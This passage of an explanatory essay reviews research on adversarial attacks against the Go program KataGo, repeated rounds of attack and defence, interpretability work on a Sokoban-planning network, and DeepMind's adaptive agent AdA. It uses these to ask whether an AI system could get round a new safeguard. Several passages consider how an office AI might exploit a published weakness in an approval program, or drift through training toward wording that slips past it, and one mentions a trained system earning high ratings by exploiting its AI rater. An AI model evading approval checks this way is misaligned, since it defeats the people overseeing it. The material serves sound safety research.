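To rule these explanations out, an expert player on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Given more visits in those positions, KataGo ranked a winning move first in 2 of the 10 with 5,000 visits, in 5 with 50,000, in 7 with 250,000 and in 8 with 500,000. More search therefore improved its judgement of rings.

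The adversary in those games was an earlier version that had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. In a sample of 25 of its wins, KataGo made its decisive mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 of the fully trained version's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Training against an opponent that searched had apparently led the adversary to favour positions where the danger was harder to find by searching.

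The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. They conclude that search helps make an agent more robust but will not make it fully robust on its own.

People wrote the code for KataGo's search around a network, but some networks learn to search internally. The limit should apply to both, because any search that stops before reaching the outcome has to rely on an estimate of how good the position is.

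### KataGo's place and the adversary's

KataGo's defeats are good evidence for the argument from brittleness, because KataGo played and looked ahead better than any human and still failed in an unfamiliar situation. This was a capability failure, since KataGo was playing to win but badly misjudged the ring. It also repeated the mistake after losing to Pelrine, because its weights were fixed and it kept no memory of earlier games. Run-time search helped it compare plans but gave it no way to find out that the estimates behind those plans were wrong, which an agent often has to do to adapt to a new situation.

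But beating KataGo took more than a strange opponent. Wang and colleagues also tried simple odd strategies, such as playing at random around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, and none worked well once KataGo had even four visits per move. Finding the situation in which KataGo collapsed took a million games of training against it. Developers do not usually train a new safeguard against the system it is meant to restrain, so a system as good at its work as KataGo is at Go might cope with an ordinary safeguard much better than KataGo coped with the ring.

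The safeguard could also have a blind spot. In the example of the company that adds an approval step, the program that approves messages might be a neural network too. Gleave, McLean and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). If one AI system supplies the feedback that trains another, the second can earn high ratings by exploiting the first one's weaknesses instead of doing its task.

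That warning concerns an overseer that is present during training. An office system whose weights were frozen before it encountered the approval program would not get the roughly one million practice attempts that the Go adversary needed. Pelrine did not need them because he could study what the adversary had found. If somebody had published a weakness in the approval program, an office system that could read and apply the description might exploit it without further training.

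## New defences for KataGo and the attacks that beat them

Once KataGo's weaknesses were public, its developer and several researchers tried to fix them. Their experiments are the closest Go comes to an AI system meeting a new safeguard, because an adversary (the system) that has learned to beat one version of KataGo now faces a repaired version (the safeguard).

### A rule against early passing

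Wang and colleagues wrote the first defence by hand. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so they allowed KataGo to pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could no longer lose. The rule made little difference to ordinary play. With 2,048 visits per move, the restricted program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one.

The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the restricted program, so the rule had completely fixed KataGo's weakness to the passing trick. Wang and colleagues then repeated their training method from scratch with the rule in place and produced the adversary that captures rings of stones. It won 95.7% of games against the restricted KataGo at 4,096 visits by exploiting a different weakness, which the rule did not cover.

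The second attack was harder to find. Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day here is one day on a V100, a processor common in AI research at the time), while training the second took 2,223. Much of the difference arose because only the second adversary practised against a KataGo that searched. A fairer comparison is with an early version of the second adversary, which could beat KataGo at a single visit per move. Training that version took 164 GPU-days, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, so the rule seems to have made that easier task take about eight times as much computation.

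The program checks the passing rule before it passes, so the rule doesn't depend on the network's judgement. The later defences tried to improve that judgement by training the network, and their success depended on how well it generalized from the training examples.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, David Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Go players online found other versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Wu added more positions. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training.

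The repair worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues later repeated this cycle with newer networks. They trained a ring adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained the same adversary against the May network for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

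The paper sums up this defence by saying that further training took the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. It doesn't give the number of visits for the 92%, and its win rates at high visits are lower. The 8% is a share of all of KataGo's training, more than half of which took place before Wu added any ring positions, so it doesn't show that the attack took less computing power than the repair.

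### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They took the early version of the second adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The adversary first prepares a group of its own stones that looks dead. KataGo then adds a stone beside one it already has there, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone. The adversary uses its next move to make the group permanently safe.

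*Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. The same kind of gift revived a whole group at move 344, and another decided the game at move 366.

KataGo would have gained nothing from these gifts even without the superko rule, and its network receives a marker for every move that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from ordinary games, where similar shapes come up but the rule almost never matters, and so did not learn the exception. The mistake resembles the Pong agents' reliance on their opponent's paddle, which was also a good guide in nearly all of their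 training.

The danger in the gift attack is only two or three moves away, so search detects it much more easily than a threatened ring. The adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs dealt with attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by alternating between the two sides, which they call iterated adversarial training:

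1. Train KataGo until it beats the current adversary. In 18% of its practice games it plays that adversary, and in the rest it plays itself, to preserve its general skill.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary further, until it wins again or uses up its computing budget.
3. Repeat with the new adversary.

They started from the KataGo network of 2022 and the original ring adversary, and did this nine times. In each round KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its latest opponent at 256 visits, and it remained good at beating the earlier ones. But the researchers kept the ninth adversary as a test and never trained KataGo against it, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

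The ninth adversary had practised against every earlier stage of the defence. To imitate an attacker without this advantage, the researchers trained another adversary against only the final KataGo, again starting from the early version that had not learned about rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to produce the defended program, counting KataGo's original training and all the adversaries used in the defence.

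This adversary also captures a ring, but one held together by "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one space wide. It is normally a strong shape, because if the opponent plays on one of the gap's two points, the defender can connect the stones by playing on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo completes the connection, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were in atari, meaning one move from capture, so the researchers named this the atari attack.

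Another adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91% of games at 512 visits. White receives extra points for moving second, so when the adversary plays Black and passes on an empty board, KataGo could win at once by passing too. It doesn't, because a precautionary setting discourages early passing. With that setting turned off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, although Tseng and colleagues think training would probably have found another ring attack.

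All these ring attacks look much the same to a person. An amateur can beat them by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. KataGo had trained on many examples but did not learn a defence that covered the next variation.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the ring weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so it may judge a large group by a local method that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which divides the board into small patches and can combine information from all of them within a single layer.

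The new program was strong enough for a serious test. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The transformer misjudged even a small ring on an 11-by-11 board. The researchers built a position that Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the position with the ring correctly.

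Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, although they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might fix it. They mention ResTNet, a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Another team found it more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still had the weakness.

### Self-play as the likely cause

Like KataGo, the transformer program learned by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues think this is a likely cause of the weakness. An opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may not push a program to explore.

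Wu gives a similar account of why the repairs keep failing. Rings vary in size, in how solidly they connect, in how many liberties the surrounding groups have and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play seldom produces rings, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups carries over to them. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and concentrate on those. A repair based on that adversary's games would then leave most of the other flaws in place.

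The researchers reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the convolutional network. They did not train a strong program without self-play for comparison, and they say the cause could be deep learning more generally. However, the transformer's one loss to a professional fits the self-play explanation. Ryan Li beat it with a complicated opening called the flying dagger, according to *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website. Early versions of KataGo also played this opening badly, until its developers added hand-made positions. Self-play therefore seems to have left the same weakness in two programs with different networks.

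Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents or a much larger collection of attacks. They also suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker learns.

### What the defences cost the attackers

The defences made attacks harder, mostly when KataGo had many visits. These are the adversaries' win rates against KataGo, with the cost of training each adversary, including any earlier adversary that it started from:

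| Version of KataGo | Attack | Fewer visits | More visits | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence against rings | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 2,223 |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 1,865 |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | New ring | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 |
| May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 |
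| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 2,434 |

*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, says that the new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, but this was not true at every level of search. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program. Its progress stalled at higher visit counts, whereas the original attack quickly carried over to them.

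A stalled attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The ninth adversary's results show that the same defended KataGo had weaknesses at 65,536 visits that the atari adversary had not found. Wang and colleagues still think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo too computationally demanding to exploit.

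Training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding one, which is encouraging if the defenders can find the attacks before anybody uses them.

The results in the table are for networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since. Its training run was still going in May 2026, when its release notes invited volunteers to donate computing time. By August, the Go study program KaTrain included KataGo version 1.18.1, and KataGo now also supports transformer networks. The old win rates can't show how vulnerable the current networks are. Running the old adversaries against them wouldn't show this either, because earlier repairs stopped the known adversaries but left KataGo open to new ones.

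### Practice against the defence

No adversary got round a new defence by working out a different attack during a game, even though the adversaries' search could use KataGo's own network, a good source of information about its likely replies. The passing adversary lost every game once the rule was in place, and the gift adversary stopped winning after KataGo trained on its positions. Further training, which changed the adversaries' weights, restored their win rates. Even with their search turned off, the gift adversary and the two weaker adversaries from the nine-round experiment won 13% to 29% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, so a good part of each attack was already in the weights.

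A fixed adversary sometimes beat a defence it had never practised against. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had trained only against the researchers' own series of repaired networks. Perhaps training against so many versions had made its attack more general. The atari adversary won only 4% against the same network, at the much lower setting of 256 visits. Neither adversary had adapted its attack to the new opponent.

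Pelrine tried the newer attacks himself and, unlike the frozen adversaries, could adapt between games. He succeeded with the December 2023 ring attack after more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

These results support the reassuring view only for a system whose weights stay fixed. If the company adds its approval program after training has ended, an office system that behaved like these adversaries would probably keep trying whatever used to work. But suppose the system keeps training with the approval program in place, and the company still rewards it for finished tasks. If a blocked message leaves a task unfinished, training would favour any wording that the program happened to let through, even if nobody intended the system to evade it.

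Similarly, the gift adversary learned during training to drag out many games until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked like wins only because the game had stopped early. When they began to count games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more heavily than any normal defeat. So further training can also remove an unwanted tactic, provided somebody notices and penalizes it.

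Retraining does not always get past a defence. An adversary that started with KataGo's own weights made no visible progress in 50 million steps of training against KataGo. The successful adversaries had the advantage of starting against weaker opponents. A system would learn much less about getting past an approval program that blocked every attempt than one that occasionally let a bad message through, since it would be rewarded each time that happened. Whoever runs the approval program may also learn less from its failures than Wu did from KataGo's, because a lost game of Go is recorded as a loss, but a wrongly approved message looks like any other approved message until somebody checks it.

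## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Programmers wrote KataGo's tree search by hand, but a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to look ahead without being given a search procedure. If training can produce a policy that works out a new plan for each situation, that policy may do things it never did in training.

### A game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and open floor and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box can also block a corridor that the player needs to reach another box. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out the later pushes before making the first.

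In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

Each of the network's three layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and carries its memory over to the next move. This design lets the network keep improving a half-finished calculation, but it does not include the rules of Sokoban or any procedure for comparing moves.

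After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. Another design with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also built harder sets from levels that earlier networks had failed ten times each. Their best networks solved 95% of the medium set and 80% of the hard set.

The larger network generalized better, as larger networks did in CoinRun. With 10,000 training levels, the generalization gap was 6.5 percentage points for the full network and 33.5 for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per move. Adding boxes is a distribution shift in the strict sense, unlike testing on new levels from the same generator. On levels with seven boxes, the full network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%.

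Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the network gained only time. Its performance on medium levels improved by about 5%. They took this as a sign of planning, but they judged by behaviour alone, and a large collection of rules of thumb might behave in much the same way.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

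Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a plan for Sokoban would consist of two labels on every square of the board. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

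To check whether the memory contained these labels, they used linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, written as a vector g, and calculates a score for each label k:

score of k = w_k · g

The researchers fit the weights w_k to records of the agent's play, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels, a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. So if the probe can predict a push the agent makes much later, the network has probably already computed that push.

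Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*).

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew over several passes through the layers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have reached the far side to push it the rest of the way. Within a few passes, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked.

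The plans also improved with extra computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and the predicted plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. They also examined the network at intervals during the first 50 million steps of training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

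### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can pick up information that a network holds but doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plan and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's own weights to the memory at chosen squares:

new g = g + w_k

On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of about the same size. These are the success rates, in per cent, over 200 levels of each type:

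| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan, though the levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a stricter test on hard levels. They redirected a box in a chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions, to allow for pushes that would have trapped the box. Changing the agent's own planned route worked in just 7.1% of cases, perhaps partly because this route matters only while the agent is not pushing a box.

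The 2024 experiments also show that the network can change its plan. When the researchers forced a poor plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better one and switched to it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though it lost points for every step. Most of the circles came in the first five steps of a level, and the plan was typically worse than usual when one began. The plan then improved faster during the circle than during other steps.

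Two experiments tested whether the agent was moving in circles to gain time. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When individual circles were replaced with waits of the same length, the agent then made the same moves for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. Training had apparently rewarded delaying until the plan was good enough.

Waiting six steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, much as Guez and colleagues had found. Without the wait, the agent's typical error was to push the first box onto a target too early and block the others. Beyond 16 steps, more waiting made the results slightly worse.

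### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the calculation from the network's weights. The memory contains 96 maps of the board, 32 in each layer. Many of these maps stand for a single direction, so a high value on a square of a "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. The network uses them roughly as follows:

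1. It marks short pieces of route next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to go straight and turns when it has to.
3. Where a route runs into a wall, the map gets a negative value. This spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

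To check the third step, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They also found the same kinds of maps and connections in four more networks they trained separately.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it closely resembles a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. The competition between routes seems to meet the broader definition of run-time search, which is comparing possible plans while acting.

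The comparison is crude, however. In one experiment, the 2025 team started the network off with two partial routes, each two squares short of the target. The complete routes were 13 and 7 squares long, and the network chose the longer one because its signal arrived stronger. The reward penalized every step, but the strength of a route's signal does not reflect its length. The network appears to value short routes because a shorter route normally connects first and is chosen.

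Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They acknowledge that they have not explained everything it does, such as how it decides when to switch between boxes. They studied only one type of network in one game, but a single example is enough to show that ordinary training by reward can produce a planning procedure.

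### Larger and stranger levels

The network's output layer accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares. To try larger ones, the 2024 team replaced this layer with small probes that read the next move from the memory. The replacement agreed with the original layer on only 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so it may have caused some of the failures. They ran it on levels from a public collection, with no further training:

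| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The network solved 87% of the levels in one set in the collection, which was made for children, and none in six other sets, which the researchers also found hard. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels. A few needed extra waiting, including one that it solved only after 128 steps of waiting. It solved another level with up to 16 steps of waiting but failed with 32 or more.

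A long route alone could make the network fail. The researchers built levels in which the agent had to push boxes through zigzag lanes, which are simple for a person because there is only one way to go. The network solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. According to the 2025 paper, the signal for a route fades as the route gets longer, and training on small boards made the connections only as strong as small boards required. When the researchers multiplied some of the weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. A larger factor could make the signals chaotic. People who understood the fault made this repair, and the network had no way to make it while playing.

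The agent also failed in ways unrelated to size. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target until time ran out.

Bush and colleagues also added boxes and targets to levels, and they removed the agent from the board. In some levels, a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route, or vanished and opened a better one. They give examples in which the network still formed workable plans, even though walls never moved in its training. They chose these examples to illustrate its planning, so the examples are evidence that it can replan, but not of how reliably it does so.

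### New routes under the old rules

The Sokoban network earned rewards only on its training levels, so the first premise of the argument from brittleness holds for it. But training selected a general procedure for finding routes, which the network also used on levels it had never seen, including some with more boxes, larger boards or a wall that suddenly appeared. The premise therefore does not by itself imply that a policy is limited to behaviour it has rehearsed.

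The CoinRun agent also handled new levels, but by running right and dodging whatever came up. The Sokoban network combined familiar pushes into long, new sequences that suited one particular board. An office system with a comparable ability might treat a blocked email as this network treated a new wall, and combine familiar steps into a route it had never used.

That would require the other steps to work as they had in training. In all of these experiments, a push still moved a box one square, boxes still could not be pulled, and the aim was still to get them onto targets. The network's weights contain part of these rules, since the connections that extend a route encode where each push will take a box. If boxes began to slide until they hit something, the network would presumably keep planning as if they moved one square at a time. A safeguard that holds messages in a queue while reporting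 them as sent would be this kind of change. To cope with it, a system would have to learn from experience what its actions now do, an ability that AdA's designers trained for directly.

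## AdA: an agent trained to adapt to unfamiliar tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, a DeepMind agent that often had to discover the rules of a task for itself, as the Sokoban network never did. With its weights fixed after training, AdA improved at tasks it had never seen about as fast as human players did. Among agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, it is the main case against the argument from brittleness.

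### A world with hidden rules

AdA moves through a simulated 3D landscape, which it sees as a small first-person image. It can pick up and carry objects, such as cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward while the goal is met.

The tasks are unusual because they have production rules, which turn some objects into others. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. In a generated task, the agent has to trigger between one and four of these rules in the right order to get the objects it needs. The generator also adds useless objects and dead ends, which are rules that can use up something the agent needs. It then picks at random which parts of the rules to hide from the agent. This system can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and AdA's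 main training run drew on a pool of 25 billion.

Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. Then the objects go back to their starting places and the agent tries again, up to six times in training. AdA keeps its memory between trials until the task changes. The memory covers about four minutes of what AdA saw, what it did and the reward it received.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore selects tasks on which AdA's regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) is high. It can't calculate regret directly, so it estimates it from the errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward. Only errors in the last trial count, because AdA may still be exploring in earlier trials. The program keeps the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret, trains AdA on them, and replaces them as it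 finds better ones. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although the program did not select for complexity.

### One task over several trials

In a test called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one. Two hidden rules apply. One pair of objects turns into a black cube when the agent combines them correctly, while another combination destroys objects that it needs. The landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up. AdA typically goes through these stages:

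1. It carries objects around and tries different combinations. It may find the right pair, or it may trigger the wrong rule and make the task impossible for the rest of that trial.
2. When the next trial begins, the objects are back in place. AdA can avoid the combination that failed, because its memory still holds what happened.
3. Once it has made a black cube, it uses the remaining trials to collect the right objects more quickly, so that it holds the cube for longer.

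AdA's score in the last of eight trials was close to that of a copy that the researchers had trained further on the test tasks. KataGo could not improve in this way, because it kept no memory of earlier games.

### Why the training rewarded finding out

All levels of a Procgen game share the same rules, so an agent that has learned them has little to gain from remembering earlier attempts. AdA's world contains tasks that look identical at the start but need different actions, so no fixed response to the opening view can solve them all. The researchers wrote four such tests with the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules. In one, the agent only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, or both will vanish.

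The benefit of memory is easy to calculate in another test. Three spheres lie in different directions, and picking up the right one produces the goal object. The agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent that forgets everything between trials can only guess, so it succeeds in an average of 2 out of 6 trials. An agent that remembers succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 from then on, for an average of 5 out of 6.

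Training on many such tasks favours networks that learn from their own history. The first premise of the argument from brittleness is also true of AdA, but its training rewarded, among other things, finding out how an unfamiliar task worked.

The type of memory also mattered. Bauer and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network, which compresses its whole history into a fixed set of numbers, did not learn to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network look up particular moments from its past, closed most of the gap between it and AdA's network, a Transformer (the design behind most language models).

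AdA may not explore as well as it could. It receives the number of remaining trials as input, so it could give up some reward in the first trial to gather information for later ones. But its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues say this could be the best policy for these tasks or a limitation of the training.

### Scores over trials and a comparison with people

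The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training pool, giving it between 1 and 13 trials on each. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA scored higher in its last trial when it had more trials. The largest gain came from the second trial. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this effect in-context improvement and treats it as a key property of the field.

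AdA never had more than six trials in training, but it kept improving up to 13 trials before it levelled off. A version trained with up to 24 trials and a memory four times as long could keep adapting for more than half an hour. AdA did as well in a single trial as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make it worse at first attempts.

To compare AdA with people, the team wrote 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the players. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' on most tasks, particularly over the first few trials.

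This comparison is fair for how fast each improved at a new task, but not for how much experience each needed to reach that level. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in this world, while the players had only the practice tasks and whatever they knew from ordinary life. Some players also reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

### The effects of size, memory and variety

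| What changed | Range tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the Transformer | 6 million to 265 million | Larger networks scored higher, most clearly when they had many trials |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps (about 1 to 9 minutes) | Longer memories led to higher scores, again mostly with many trials |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool led to higher scores, and the larger of two networks gained more from it |
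| Layout of the training world | An empty room or 4,000 landscapes | In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse; with varied landscapes, gains continued to at least 75 million |

Larger networks gained more from extra trials than smaller ones did, so size helped adaptation even more than it helped first attempts. The gains were especially large on the tasks where agents scored lowest. Like the Procgen results, this suggests that larger systems may be less brittle.

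But larger networks did better only under certain conditions. A network with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It did better only after spending its first 4 billion training steps partly imitating a smaller network that had already been trained. When the researchers gave every network the same total computing, the best had about 57 million weights, because larger ones got less practice. They suspect this was partly because the code ran the larger networks inefficiently. When they counted only the computing used for learning, performance still rose with size, though less steeply.

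### Tasks that AdA could not solve

In a test called Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects close together, but both vanish if it touches them, so it has to push them with a third object. People could do this, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues point out that situations that require using one object as a tool to move another are extremely rare in AdA's world.

AdA also failed at Transform to Transport, where, again, touching the objects destroys them. The agent has to turn one of them into something it can carry, move it, and then turn it back. AdA had practised similar individual steps, so unfamiliar physics can't fully explain the failure.

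The researchers tried to help AdA by demonstrating the solution. During the first trial, a person controlled AdA's body while its memory recorded what happened, and AdA took over from the second trial. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but they helped with some tasks. In one, AdA tended to head for a black cube when the goal was a yellow one, and a single demonstration corrected this. Demonstrations did not help with Spacer Tool or Transform to Transport. The researchers suggest these tasks were too far from AdA's training.

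### What an adaptable agent must have learned

AdA shows that training can produce an agent that adapts. Two theorems from DeepMind concern what any such agent must know.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision to maximize some utility, a number measuring how good the result is. A distribution shift σ changes one or more features of the environment. The agent copes with the shift if its average utility is within a small margin δ of the best possible:

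average utility under σ ≥ best possible average utility under σ − δ

They prove that if an agent copes with a large enough set of shifts, somebody who knew its policy for every shift could work out an approximate causal model of the environment. A causal model records which features affect which others, and how strongly. The recovered model is more accurate the smaller δ is, and exact at δ = 0. They also prove the converse, that somebody with a good enough causal model can find good policies under such shifts.

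Pong roughly illustrates why. A record of the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle does not show which one's movement causes the other's. An agent that plays well both when the paddle freezes and when the ball changes course must in some sense have learned the direction of causation.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This fits a diagnosis better than a game of Pong, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
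- The agent knows what has changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment, and who has to adjust without any trial and error.
- The agent copes with shifts in every feature that affects the result. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have a less complete model.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a feature can change without altering the average result.

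Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that pursues many goals in one environment whose rules stay the same. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

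|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

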